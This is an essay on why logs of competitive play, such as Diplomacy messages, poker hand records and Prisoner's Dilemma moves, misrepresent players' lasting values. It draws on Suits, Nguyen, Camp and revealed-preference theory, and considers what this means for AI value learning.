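# Why behavior logged inside competitive games misrepresents what the players value

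## What does a game log record, and what would count as a player's values?

A game log is a stored record of the situations that players met in a game and the actions they took there. Chess servers, poker sites and video game publishers keep enormous numbers of these logs, and AI developers can use them to train programs to act by imitating people. Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) describes one of the companies already training AI on gameplay. Some researchers have proposed that a machine might also be able to work out from players' logged choices what people want, and that developers could then build AI systems that act on it. The usual objection is that competitive games reward particular conduct with points, rank or victory, so their logs mostly show what the game rewards.

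### A broken alliance and a bluff

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe just before the First World War. Seven players each command one great power, and all submit their orders at the same time. There are no dice, and the larger force wins any battle. A player rarely has enough units to attack alone, so players spend much of the game talking in private to arrange support from one another (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015, *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*).

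The University of Maryland's *Diplomacy* dataset contains 17,289 messages from 12 such games. In one game Russia opened, in spring 1901, by proposing an alliance to Turkey. Turkey agreed and suggested that both stay out of the Black Sea, and Russia accepted that too. By the fall of 1902 Turkey was asking Russia to withdraw a fleet from the Black Sea. Three years later Russia had a score of 7 and Turkey had 0, and Russia wrote: "Hey sorry for stabbing you earlier, it was an especially hard choice". (Stabbing is the players' word for turning on an ally.)

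For each message, the file gives the text, the sender and receiver, the season and year, the sender's score and the gap between the two players' scores. It also includes labels from the players themselves, which is very unusual in a game log. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HateOffensive*, which describes this dataset despite its title, "true" means that the sender meant a message as truthful, or that the receiver took it that way. Russia labeled both the offer of an alliance and the promise about the Black Sea false, while Turkey labeled both true.

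Without those labels, the exchange of spring 1901 looks like two allies making a plan. Niculae and colleagues, who studied other Diplomacy games, had to identify betrayals from the orders in hindsight. They counted a run of mutual support as a friendship, and a friendship that ended in at least two hostile acts as a betrayal. Some orders were still ambiguous. Two players who try to move into the same empty territory may be fighting over it, or may be allies who have agreed to block each other so that nobody gets in. They left such moves out of their definition of hostility.

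Even with the labels, the file doesn't show why Russia lied. Russia may have done it to win, for the fun of lying, or in the belief that Turkey would strike first. The file also doesn't show whether the person playing Russia would defend the lies a week later. In the last message, Russia explained that the choice was hard because Turkey is usually their favorite country to play, and said it was "cool" to take part in the study. That message is weak evidence, but it is more informative about the person than the 7 points are.

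Poker logs record less. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (Kim, 2023) proposes a standard file format that requires the forced bets, the size of the later bets, each player's starting chips and the list of actions in order. Names, place, date and commentary are optional. In its example from the 2019 World Series of Poker, question marks replace the cards of the two players who folded. A bluff is a bet on a hand that the bettor does not think is the best, made so that better hands will fold. When a bluff works, the bluffer need not show the cards. If they stay hidden, the log shows the same bet, fold and question marks as it would for a strong hand. A poker site knows the hidden cards and can add them, but the log still doesn't record what the bluffer thought the opponent held or why the bluffer was playing at all.

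A game log records situations, actions and results, but not the player's beliefs or reasons, or what the player would endorse on reflection.

### Score, goal, reasons, values

A statement like "the log shows what players want" runs four different things together.

The score is what the rules count as doing well, such as winning, points or rank. Anyone can learn what it is from the rulebook, without watching a game.

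The goal during play is what the player is trying to bring about while the game lasts. It is usually a good score, but the rules don't require that, and a parent may try to lose to a small child. Serious players of the same game also differ in their goals. In Diplomacy, a solo victory carries the most prestige, but Niculae and colleagues report that allies often settle for a shared one.

The reasons for playing are why the person sat down to play in the first place, such as money, company, exercise or boredom.

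A person's lasting values are what they care about over the long term and would endorse on reflection, whether or not they are playing a game. A player's wish to take Turkey's last city doesn't count because it doesn't last. A gambling habit may last for decades, but it doesn't count either if the gambler would disown it on reflection.

An example in *Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen 2019) separates all four. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen took up racquetball with a spouse. The score is points. The goal during play is to win, and Nguyen has to pursue it wholeheartedly or the games are no fun. The reasons for playing are health and enjoyment. Winning is not among Nguyen's lasting values, and it would be rather unpleasant if one of the two always won. Nguyen calls such a goal a disposable end, because a player can drop it without significant damage to their "enduring value system" (quoted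 in Camp). If a professional offered free lessons to Nguyen alone, someone who cared about winning would accept, but Nguyen could quite reasonably refuse because the lessons would spoil the match-up.

That refusal is the best evidence in the story of what Nguyen cares about, but it happens off the court. A complete record of the couple's rallies would omit it and show Nguyen trying hard to beat his spouse.

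The four can also align. Nguyen's example is poker for money, where the player wants to win because winning pays. Here the log is a better guide to what the player values, but it still does not record whether the money is for rent, a child's school fees or more poker.

The difference between conduct and values matters when anyone judges players by a game log. In the games that Niculae and colleagues studied, a friendship was about five times as likely to turn into enmity as enmity was to turn into friendship, and a two-season friendship had a 35% chance of ending. These figures don't show that people are disloyal, because the rules also push players apart. As *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) points out, the ultimate goal of Diplomacy is for one player to win, so alliances will fall apart. But the rules don't explain everything. Among pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons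 or more, the chance of betrayal was 23%, so plenty of players kept an old alliance under the same rules that tempted others to break one. The counts are consistent with those players being loyal people, but they may also have been cautious tacticians.

### Two ways to learn from a log, and a complication

Machine learning has two main ways to use such records. Here, *s* is a situation, *a* is the action a player took in it, and π (a "policy") is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

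Imitation learning, also called behavior cloning, trains a model to predict and repeat the actions in the record. In one line, it looks for the policy that makes the logged actions most probable:

maximize over π: Σᵢ log π(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*)

A model that imitates poker logs well will bluff about as often as the players did, and in about the same situations, without any hypothesis about why they bluffed.

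Reward learning tries to infer the goals that would explain the behavior. When the evidence is a set of demonstrations, researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. Write *R* for a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the player wants it, and π_R for the way someone who wanted *R* would act. Then:

P(*R* | log) ∝ P(*R*) × Πᵢ π_R(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*)

A candidate goal is more credible the more likely someone with that goal would be to do what the log shows, and the more plausible the goal was beforehand. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine learning researchers, explain that this method is attractive for AI safety because any record of human behavior could provide data about human values. The difficulty, they explain, is that nobody observes preferences or beliefs directly, so a mistake about one leads to a mistake about the other. For example, if someone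 walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk.

A model can predict someone's actions well and still be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time.

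Inference from games has a further gap of its own, because the *R* that best explains a player's moves within a game is, at most, their goal during play. Inferring their reasons for playing, or their lasting values, from that goal requires an extra premise that is not in the formula.

In a competitive game, though, each player's best action depends on what the others do. Game theorists handle this with equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing strategy alone. *Game Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, informally describes the usual version as one in which each player's action is the best one given that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. A payoff is a number for how much a player wants an outcome, all motives included, so it may differ from the score.

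In a very small poker game, the pot holds 2 chips. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser, and only she sees it. She may bet 2 chips or check (decline to bet). If she checks, the card decides who gets the pot. If she bets, Bob can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 2 chips of his own. If both players care only about chips, Ann bets all her winners. How often should she bet a loser?

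If Ann never bluffs, Bob folds to every bet, so she would profit by bluffing. If she always bluffs, Bob always calls and her bluffs lose. Calling gains Bob 4 chips against a bluff and costs him 2 against a winner, so he is indifferent when Ann bluffs with exactly half of her losing cards. Ann is indifferent about bluffing when Bob calls half the time, so these two strategies form an equilibrium. If the bet is cut to 1 chip, her bluffing rate falls to a third, though she is no more honest than before.

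Suppose that Ann dislikes bluffing as much as she dislikes losing a chip, and that Bob knows this. In equilibrium, again with the 2-chip bet, she still bluffs with half of her losing cards, because that rate leaves Bob indifferent between calling and folding, and his payoffs have not changed. Bob now calls a quarter of the time rather than half, so Ann's dislike of bluffing affects his logged actions but not hers. Real players don't follow equilibrium strategies exactly, and Ann would stop bluffing altogether if she hated it enough, so this example shows only what can happen in a log, not what usually does.

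### How game data came to be proposed as evidence of what people want

Some years before the current wave of AI, a writer from the UK's Digital Creativity Labs suggested in a World Economic Forum article (2017) that data from millions of players amounts to "a huge online psychology experiment" on what people want from AI.

Stuart Armstrong (2020) made a more specific request in *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?*, a short post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Armstrong was working on ways to deduce human preferences and wanted to test them on data from more than a thousand real people making non-trivial decisions in circumstances that were not too complicated. Armstrong's examples included people playing simple games. In the comments, Max Daniel suggested chess and online poker, along with auctions, elections and online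 dating. Ozzie Gooen suggested the main decisions in chess and in StarCraft, a strategy video game, such as which race or strategy a player will pick. Ofer linked two datasets from the building game Minecraft.

Games are an appealing place to test methods for inferring values because they have clear options, exact records and huge numbers of players, which is what Armstrong had asked for. A method that fails on chess is also unlikely to work on less structured decisions, such as whether to marry.

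Charlie Steiner replied that it was "a little dull" for the score to be a good proxy of human value. If the players of a game simply want a high score, a successful algorithm will study a million matches and report only that, which was already clear from the rules. Steiner preferred games of aesthetic choice, such as The Sims, where players build houses and run households, games about building contraptions, or even just the screen on which a player designs a character. *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency*, a philosophy article, makes a similar distinction, saying that most games come with goals and that Minecraft and The Sims are perhaps exceptions. Steiner also noted that designing a character may involve too little planning to be instructive, while an open-world game that leaves room for self-expression offers so many possible actions that the data becomes hard to use.

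Gordon Seidoh Worley, also replying to Armstrong, mentioned a 2018 challenge about building a dataset to train AI on human values. Worley had won it by arguing that the approach wouldn't work.

Six years later, a team at Microsoft Research built something close to what Steiner had in mind. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) collected 44,226 choices by 8,167 players in six interactive stories, with no rival to beat. At each branching point, the player picks what happens next, usually from four options, and the system logs the option chosen, the options rejected and how long the player took. Each choice then becomes a set of comparisons that rank the chosen option above each of the others. Xu and colleagues call these revealed preferences, borrowing the economists' idea that people's choices are their preferences, or at least reveal them.

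Dropping the competition removes one distortion, but the four-way distinction still applies. The dataset is about what players want to happen next in a story, and someone who picks the violent option may just like a good fight scene. Xu and colleagues infer that people took part for enjoyment from the fact that the players were unpaid volunteers. This inference is sensible, but it is based on how the team recruited the players rather than on the log.

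### Three strengths of the objection

People who say game logs misrepresent what players value may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The weak thesis is that logs alone do not determine values. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Under the weak thesis, lasting values are not identifiable from logs, so two people with different values could leave the same log, however long they played. Ann with and without her conscience is nearly an example, but Bob's half of the record distinguishes the two cases. Someone who wants to use game data could readily accept the weak thesis and look for other evidence to add.

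The middle thesis is that the obvious reading of logs gets values wrong. That reading takes conduct at face value, so if the player running Russia lies to Turkey, that player must care little about honesty. The thesis is a claim about actual people, and it could be true for Diplomacy and false for The Sims. It could also be false while the weak thesis is true. If people who lie in the game also lied at work, the obvious reading would be right about them, even though no log could have proved it.

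The strong thesis is that no method can recover players' values from logs, even if it accounts for the rules, models what the players believed and uses outside information about them. A single clear success would refute this thesis. Nguyen's example of refused lessons suggests looking for one in choices where winning conflicts with something else the player cares about.

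## Why do players pursue goals they do not care about outside the game?

Nguyen tries as hard as he can to win at racquetball, yet he would turn down free lessons that would help him win more often. Explanations of this pattern usually start from the philosopher Bernard Suits, whose dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978) defines what it is to play a game. Suits had already gone through the definition piece by piece in *The Elements of Sport* (1973).

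### Obstacles by choice

Without its rules, golf's goal is just to get a ball into a hole. Suits calls this the pre-lusory goal (from *ludus*, Latin for game) because anyone can describe it without mentioning golf. The easy way to reach it is to carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in, but the rules make the player hit the ball with a club. Suits calls such rules constitutive. They prohibit the most efficient means to the goal, and someone who breaks one has stopped playing golf. To win, a player must reach the goal by the permitted means, so a golfer who drops the ball in by hand achieves the pre-lusory goal but does not win.

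Chess fits the definition less well, because no one can explain checkmate without explaining how the pieces move. But the final arrangement of the pieces is easy to describe, and a player who wanted only that arrangement could set it up by hand.

Suits uses the term "lusory attitude" for a player's willingness to accept rules only because they make the game possible. He imagines two travelers heading to C, where a rule forbids going through B, the fastest way. Smith wants to hear a concert at C. After learning that B isn't dangerous, Smith grumbles, agrees to go around, and starts a petition to abolish the rule. Jones refuses to sign. Jones has no particular interest in being at C, but is racing to get there before Robinson without going through B, and that race can't exist without the rule.

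A log of journeys would show Smith and Jones taking the same detour to the same place, and only Smith wants to be there.

Suits's short version of the definition is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He meant it to cover every game. Nguyen thinks it fails for some, such as the storytelling game Fiasco, which has no real obstacles, but it suits competitive games well. It even covers poker, where the pot is worth having outside the game. In a passage of *The Grasshopper* quoted in Theopolis Institute's *Rule-Governed Games* (2014), Suits says the aim in poker is to gain money only in accordance with the rules.

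The lusory attitude explains why a player accepts the rules, but not what the player wants from the activity. Suits says that a long-distance runner could truthfully give any of three purposes for entering a race: to take part in it, to win it, or to cross the finish line ahead of the others. He classes taking part as a goal of life, like wealth or glory, rather than a goal of the game.

### Wanting to win for the sake of trying

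In *Games*, a book about games as an art form, Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of play by why the player wants to win. In achievement play, the player wants to win either for its own sake or for something that winning brings, such as money or fame. In striving play, the player takes up an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. This reverses the usual order of motivation, in which people put up with the means to get the end.

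The distinction between striving and achievement players is different from the one between wanting a thing for itself and wanting it for its results. Someone who runs marathons for health is a striving player, though health is a result, because they get the exercise even if they finish 4,000th. Someone who wants victory for its own sake is an achievement player even if there is no prize. One person can be both, like a poker player who enjoys the struggle and wants the money.

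Nguyen uses what he calls stupid games to show that striving play exists. These games are fun only if all the players try to win, and funniest when they fail. In Telephone, children whisper a message around a circle and then compare the result with the original. If they garbled it on purpose, there would be no failure to laugh at, so they have to sincerely try to pass the message on, even though a perfect transmission would be disappointing.

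Someone who plays for the struggle still has to want to win while the game lasts. Nguyen describes a friend whose ten-year-old son was beating him at Monopoly. Whenever the father was about to go bankrupt, the boy gave him some cash so that he could keep beating him. The boy had kept his reason for playing in mind and acted on it directly. An adult who did the same at chess would avoid strong moves and throw away won positions to prolong the struggle, and would never become absorbed in a desperate game. Nguyen concludes that players put their larger purpose out of mind and treat winning as if it were their final goal. He describes this as a temporary agent nested inside the lasting one. The lasting agent still checks now and then whether the game is fun, and will stop it for a fire alarm or a text from a friend in distress.

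A player's wish to win may be real or only pretended. One argument that it isn't real adapts an example from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. A car salesman takes a pill that makes him want moonroofs, because enthusiasm sells cars. Later he loses the job, and the company offers him a discount on a car with a moonroof. He has no reason to buy it, since he acquired the desire only because it was useful. Millgram infers that it was never a real desire. Nguyen replies that the salesman needed only to have the desire, while a player needs to act on it, because without the action there is no struggle. This seems right as far as it goes, since the wish to win does determine the player's moves. It doesn't rule out the view that the player pretends to want to win and chooses moves accordingly, but the dispute hardly matters for reading a log, because the moves are the same on either view.

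Nguyen describes friends opening a new board game in which whoever collects the most green tokens wins. Before they read the rules, none of them cares about green tokens. For the next two hours they fret over the tokens and plot to take them from one another, and then they put them away in a plastic bag. A log of the game would show several people working hard, skillfully and at one another's expense for something none of them wants after the game ends.

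If a striving player and an achievement player choose their moves in the same way, reward learning can't distinguish them, however long the log is. Every move is equally likely under both explanations, so even after ten thousand games the odds between them haven't changed.

The choice that reveals what players value often happens outside play, as with the refused lessons. In Sign, a role-playing game about deaf children who invent a language, each player has a secret truth to communicate without speech. Nguyen added a house rule that nobody may reveal their truth afterwards, so the players never learn whether they succeeded. That rule would make no sense if they cared about success in any lasting way, but a log of their signs would not include it. The Monopoly boy is a rare case in which a player's larger purpose shows up in the moves themselves. His log shows repeated gifts of money to an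 opponent in trouble, and the obvious reading of those gifts is badly wrong.

### What agreeing to play changes

Players also do things to one another that would be wrong elsewhere. A boxer punches a stranger in the face, and a poker player tries to trick a friend out of money. Nguyen argues that in a good game, such attacks become obstacles that the other player came to overcome.

Lying in a game differs from lying outside it largely because the players have consented to it, which requires that they understand what they are consenting to. *The Moral Poker Face* argues that bluffing in a game depends on the players knowing that bluffing is part of it, and that people lack this knowledge in everyday situations. When Russia lied to Turkey about the Black Sea in a game of Diplomacy, Turkey's player had joined knowing that players tell such lies. The game's log records the lie but not this shared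 understanding.

A lie told in a game is weak evidence of dishonesty because the players have agreed to allow it, and it isn't evidence of honesty either. A scrupulous person and a swindler can both bluff at poker, but the swindler would also deceive people who hadn't agreed to play.

In a 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article, Albert Carr argued that business, like poker, is a game with its own rules, which permit bluffs that private morality would condemn. *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, a teaching outline of the article, lists the factual claims behind his argument: typical business practices break ordinary moral rules, such as the rule to tell the whole truth; many business people accept this; and anyone who refuses to join in is at a serious disadvantage.

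Even if all of that is true, it covers only people who know the rules and chose to play by them. Most people can't avoid buying food or earning a living the way a poker player can avoid the table. A customer whose dealer deceives them about a car's brakes never agreed to play, and neither did a family living downstream of a factory. Sherwood's *A Lie Is a Lie* goes further and rejects five defenses of lying even between business negotiators: consent, self-defense, the greater good, duties to a client or employer, and practicality. On this view, a lie in a negotiation is no less wrong than a lie anywhere else, though strong enough reasons could still outweigh the wrong.

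A position in between is possible. Two experienced negotiators haggling over a house may each accept the risk that the other's "lowest price" is false, without agreeing that the other may lie. Accepting that risk would excuse some bluffs about price, but not the lie about the brakes. So before treating a recorded deception as evidence of someone's character, a reader has to know who the other party was and what they had accepted, which can't be determined from the recorded words alone.

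### Professionals, cheats and other awkward players

Professionals seem to contradict Suits's definition, which says that players accept the rules for the sake of the activity, because professionals accept them to earn a living. Suits tries to resolve this by separating the attitude anyone needs in order to play from the further motives of particular players, such as the hope of a cash prize. Nguyen's account handles professionals more easily, because it can class them as achievement players. They stop caring about green tokens when the game ends but still care about winning, so their logs do reflect a lasting interest.

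Some people do want to win for its own sake, and Suits invented an extreme example. Mario Stewart is driving in the race of the century when a child crawls onto the track. Leaving the track means disqualification, so Mario runs over the child and finishes the race. Suits argues that Mario is still playing the game, because he broke no constitutive rule, as he would have by cutting across the infield. Mario cares more about racing than about the child's life. Winning is not a disposable end for him, since a striving driver would have steered off the track. But a log of only the cars' positions and lap times would show Mario driving a clean race, and his earlier laps could have looked the same as those of drivers who would have swerved.

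Nguyen grants that people who let someone else win are an exception to his picture of total absorption. Parents choose moves for a child's enjoyment, and chess tutors choose them for what the student will learn. These moves look like bad play in a log, so an algorithm built on the assumption that everyone is trying to win will rate the tutor as weak at chess. Such kindness can also be unfair to other players. Poker1's *My personal poker code of ethics* calls going easy on a friend cheating, because it misleads the other players about what the bets mean. It advises generous players to win the money honestly and give it to the friend later. If a player does this, the log will record them taking the friend's chips but not the later gift.

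Cheats want the result without the obstacles. The Marginalian (2026) summarizes Suits's three kinds of false player: triflers recognize the rules but not the goal, cheats recognize the goal but not the rules, and spoilsports recognize neither. Secretly removing the obstacles would ruin the game for someone who came for the struggle, so a cheat probably wants something that follows from looking like the winner, such as money or admiration. Cheats can be hard to identify from logs, since a chess player who secretly copies a computer's moves leaves a log of excellent chess. Conversely, a hockey player who commits a foul on purpose and serves the penalty may not be cheating. Suits points out that taking a penalty is sometimes good tactics, and that the rules themselves specify it.

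Harassment is different because it can happen without breaking the game's rules. Someone who joins a shooting game agrees to let strangers shoot at their character, but not to let them send threats between rounds. The score doesn't reward threats either, so players can't excuse them as simply doing what the game rewards. A chat log can therefore be better evidence about a person than a record of kills. It is still imperfect, since friends may affectionately insult one another in words that would look vicious to an outsider.

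### Do players really leave themselves at the door?

Several of these cases depend on how completely people shut out the rest of their lives while playing. In *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in “Games”*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2023) accepts that a player can acquire a real but temporary wish to win, but doubts that this wish is usually sealed off from the player's other concerns. In Camp's experience, even skilled, engaged players keep track of their relationships with the people around the table, and their hopes and worries about those people affect which moves look attractive. Players who do become wholly absorbed may have slipped into achievement play without noticing, so that for the moment they really want to win and not just to struggle.

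Camp also holds that conduct in a game can show something about the player. Camp hates Monopoly partly because playing it reveals an ability to enjoy ruining other people, even though the attitude can be set aside afterwards. *Train*, a board game by Brenda Romero, depends on a similar reaction. Players work out how to move yellow pieces across the board efficiently, then realize that in the fiction they are shipping prisoners to concentration camps. Players who feel complicit evidently don't think "it was only a game" excuses what they did.

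Enjoying a goal inside a game is evidence about a player's capacities more than their values. Someone who learns that they can enjoy bankrupting a friend in Monopoly has learned something true, but most people can enjoy many things that they would never choose outside a game. Camp would also question how firm people's lasting values are to begin with. Camp suggests that people are more like chameleons, changing how they act from one setting to the next, and that much of their agency lies in choosing which settings to enter and which habits to cultivate. If that is right, we can learn as much about a person from their choice to spend every evening at Monopoly as from the opinions they hold on reflection. A log covering months of someone's play would capture some of that choice, since it records which game they came back to, but not what they gave up for it.

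Quill Kukla (2021), in *Sculpted Agency and the Messiness of the Landscape*, objects on moral grounds to Nguyen's claim that, under the right conditions, players needn't treat one another's interests as valuable during a game. Kukla answers that moral norms are the ones nobody gets to suspend. People come to games for mixed reasons. A new girlfriend wants the group to accept her, an executive wants business contacts, and a ten-year-old wants time with his father. If the boy feels humiliated on the basketball court, his father may have to stop blocking every shot, even though the rules allow blocking and it would win him the game. Players can agree to set such concerns aside, Kukla says, but the agreement is fragile and limited.

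Much of this moral conduct does not show in the moves. A player can make the same Monopoly move kindly or obnoxiously, depending on tone, posture and timing. Kukla once saw a boxer who was clearly winning stop mid-round to wipe the blood and sweat out of her opponent's eye and hug her briefly, which a log of punches would show as a gap of a few seconds before the fighting resumed.

Replying to Camp in *Games Unlike Life*, Nguyen still maintains that games are distinctive in how they regulate which reasons may cross between the game and the rest of life. Many reasons can cross under this view. For example, a friend's distress can be a reason to stop the game without being a reason to play a weaker card.

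How much of players' outside values enters their play is an empirical question, but both sides argue mostly from examples and their own experience of playing. Experiments on players' moral choices bear on it more directly. Even if Camp and Kukla are right that players bring more of themselves into the game, logs remain hard to interpret. The mix of motives is unknown, so a passive move might come from tact, boredom, respect for a coach or a plan to win later. Their cases do undermine the idea that logs capture nothing of the person. The father who stops blocking shots gives up points to spare his son's feelings, and a detailed enough log would record those lost points.

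### When the score takes over

Players do not always drop a game's goal when the game ends. Nguyen calls it value capture when a simplified, often numerical version of a person's values replaces the richer values themselves. Kukla's example is someone who wants to be fit and healthy, buys a fitness tracker, and ends up wanting to take 10,000 steps a day.

Games have clear goals, which makes it tempting to set similar goals elsewhere. At work or in a family, people have to balance many vague aims, while in a game they know exactly what counts as doing well. The game designer Jane McGonigal took this as a reason to bring leaderboards, rankings and badges into work, chores and education. Nguyen thinks she misunderstands why games are safe. Players can simplify a goal to get a better struggle because they drop the goal when the game ends. Someone who simplifies a lasting aim in the same way also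 gets a better struggle, but is now aiming at something else. For example, someone with a step tracker may pace the hallway at 11 p.m. to reach their target when sleep would have done more for their health.

Camp describes a related danger, that players may keep a game's habits of attention even after they drop its goal. A kind person who plays Monopoly to please a child may become quicker to notice when other people are short of money and open to exploitation. We cannot tell from Camp's example or Kukla's how often any of this happens.

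Some players do come to care about a game's goal outside the game, and in their case the objection to game logs partly reverses. Imagine someone who takes up online chess because they find it beautiful. After some years they choose opponents they can beat, avoid interesting openings that lose them points, and feel sick when their rating falls. An algorithm that infers a real and lasting concern with the rating from this player's log is right. But the rating system helped produce that concern, so the log partly records the game's effect on the player. The concern also may not be a value in the full sense, because the player might be dismayed to see it written down. Distinguishing this player from one who would happily endorse the same ambition would take a conversation, or at least some evidence of what they do when they aren't being rated.

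## Can a choice made inside a game reveal a preference?

Some economists think choices are the only evidence about preferences worth using, and some of them add that a preference is just a pattern of choices. A game log is a long list of choices, so on this view it should be very good evidence of what players prefer.

### Three meanings of "revealed preference"

The idea goes back to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Economists at the time explained what people buy by their preferences, often using utility, a number for how much a person wants something. Nobody knew how to measure utility, so Samuelson tried to derive the same predictions about demand from observable choices alone. His main assumption was that people choose consistently, so a shopper who takes tea when coffee is also on offer should not take coffee on another day when tea is on offer. Economists call this the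 weak axiom of revealed preference.

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces how a theory meant to get rid of utility ended up providing tools for calculating it. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger consistency condition has exactly the same implications for demand as the older theory of utility. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices.

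Beck separates three ideas that go by the name "revealed preference". The first is a research program, which builds a utility function from the choices people have made and uses it to predict choices they have not yet faced. The second is that economists should consider only what people choose as evidence, not what they say or what psychologists learn about them. The third is about what preferences are. On this view, "she prefers tea to coffee" just means that she would choose tea in certain circumstances where coffee is available.

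A person can accept one of these without the others. Reward learning, like the research program, fits a function to choices, but someone who uses it can still treat chat messages as evidence. The thesis about evidence would exclude the labels Diplomacy players used to mark their own lies. The thesis about what preferences are would make a log of choices an accurate record of preferences almost by definition, but would leave open whether those preferences reflect the players' values.

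### A game whose payoffs come from choices

The game theorist Ken Binmore applies the idea to games. Binmore's usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Adam and Eve each choose between cooperating (Dove) and not cooperating (Hawk) without knowing what the other will do. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, discusses a version with these payoffs, Adam's first:

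| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam plays Dove** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Adam plays Hawk** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Adam gets 1 more from Hawk than from Dove, whatever Eve does. He gets 4 rather than 3 if she plays Dove, and 2 rather than 1 if she plays Hawk. If *p* is the probability that she plays Dove, his expected payoff is 2*p* + 2 from Hawk and 2*p* + 1 from Dove. Eve faces the same payoffs, so both play Hawk and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both played Dove.

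Adam's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma only record what he would choose, so Binmore calls it "nonsense" to say that he plays Hawk because it has the higher payoff. A theorist first asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove. If the answer is Hawk, the theorist writes a larger number for Hawk in that column, then asks the same question for the case where Eve has chosen Hawk. If a real Adam plays Dove, Binmore concludes that the theorist wrote down the wrong numbers and that Adam was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

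Lehtinen agrees that payoffs should include everything that motivates the players, such as sympathy for Eve or a dislike of breaking promises, and that theorists should not add new motives halfway through an analysis. The dispute is about whether anyone could infer those payoffs from how people play.

### What a log of the game leaves out

Lehtinen gives two reasons why nobody could. The first is that game theory predicts equilibrium play, so if the matrix is right, a log of Adam and Eve's games contains only Hawk against Hawk and none of the other three outcomes. This matters less for real logs than for the theory, because beginners make mistakes and experts experiment. A million games of chess include plenty of moves that no equilibrium would contain.

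The other reason applies to any log, however varied. Each player controls only one side of the game, so no player ever gets to choose among all the outcomes. The four cells of the matrix form six pairs. If Eve plays Dove, Adam's move decides between the two cells in the left-hand column, and if she plays Hawk, it decides between the two on the right. The other four pairs, including mutual Dove against mutual Hawk (peace against war), all involve a change in Eve's move, which Adam doesn't control. He also has to move without knowing which column he is in, so the log shows a choice between two gambles, not between two outcomes.

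If we add 3 to both of Adam's payoffs in the right-hand column, he gets 5 from Hawk and 4 from Dove when Eve plays Hawk. This second Adam prefers mutual Hawk (5) to mutual Dove (3), but he plays just as the first Adam did because Hawk still beats Dove by exactly 1 in each column. The first Adam would sign a binding treaty requiring both players to choose Dove, and the second would refuse, but we couldn't learn this from any number of games played without a treaty.

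Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, find the same gap in a game where the players' interests coincide. Each player chooses *a* or *b*. Both like it best when they both choose *a*, second best when they both choose *b*, and least when they choose differently. A player's moves can reveal a preference for matching the other player, but not a preference for matching on *a* over matching on *b*, because neither player can move for the other. If both players choose *b*, the log looks the same whether they like that outcome best or are stuck there and would rather both choose *a*.

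A choice can also suggest a preference the player doesn't have. Lehtinen borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth. If he doesn't, each of them gets a payoff of 2. If he proposes and she accepts, he gets 3 and she gets 1. If she refuses, he gets 1 and she gets 3. Elizabeth would therefore refuse, and if Darcy knows this, he doesn't propose. He then appears uninterested, though marrying her is the outcome he wants most. He also can't reveal that preference by choosing acceptance over refusal, because Elizabeth makes that choice.

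Binmore's questions to Adam avoid some of this trouble because they concern one-person decisions in which Eve has already chosen, rather than moves in the game. Lehtinen accepts that payoffs can describe what players would choose in such hypothetical situations, but points out that we can't learn the payoffs this way because nobody has observed those choices. Anyone who has only a log faces the same problem. Turn-based games help a little, because a player who moves last, after seeing the opponent's move, actually faces one of Binmore's questions. But even that player never chooses between peace and war.

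Lehtinen allows that experimenters can learn about people's preferences from games if they assume something about how the players think. For example, they might assume that the players are in equilibrium and infer the payoffs that would make the observed moves an equilibrium. The inferred payoffs are then only as reliable as the assumption, and the same data can't also be used to test it. This supports the weak thesis, that logs alone do not determine what players value, but not the strong thesis, that no method could recover their values even with outside information.

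### Points, beliefs and the last apple

A log usually records the score but not the payoffs. *Testing game theory* (Weibull, 2000) uses "game protocol" for the rules of an interaction and its material results, such as how much money each player receives. A protocol becomes a game only when someone adds the players' preferences. Experimenters usually specify the protocol carefully and then assume the preferences.

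Weibull's example is a bargaining game over a sum of money. A proposer can split it equally, which ends the game, or propose to keep 90% and give the responder 10%. The responder can accept the unequal split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. The game can go three ways, and each player could rank them in six orders without ties, so this one protocol could be any of 36 games. If both players care only about their own money, the proposer will ask for 90% and the responder will accept.

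In many experiments with bargaining games of this type, proposers offered much more than the minimum and responders rejected small shares. Researchers first took this as a failure of equilibrium theory, but Weibull argues that the experiments refuted only a combination of assumptions about what the players wanted, what they knew and how they reasoned. The same logged equal split could come from a proposer who likes equal splits best or from one who wanted the 90% and offered half only for fear of a rejection.

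The greedy proposer's offer depends on a belief about the responder, and beliefs are central to Hausman's case against revealed preference. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, and that attempts to apply it to games show especially clearly why economists need to consider unobservable states of mind. Steinhardt and Evans illustrated the same difficulty with the closed café, as did Beck with the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream.

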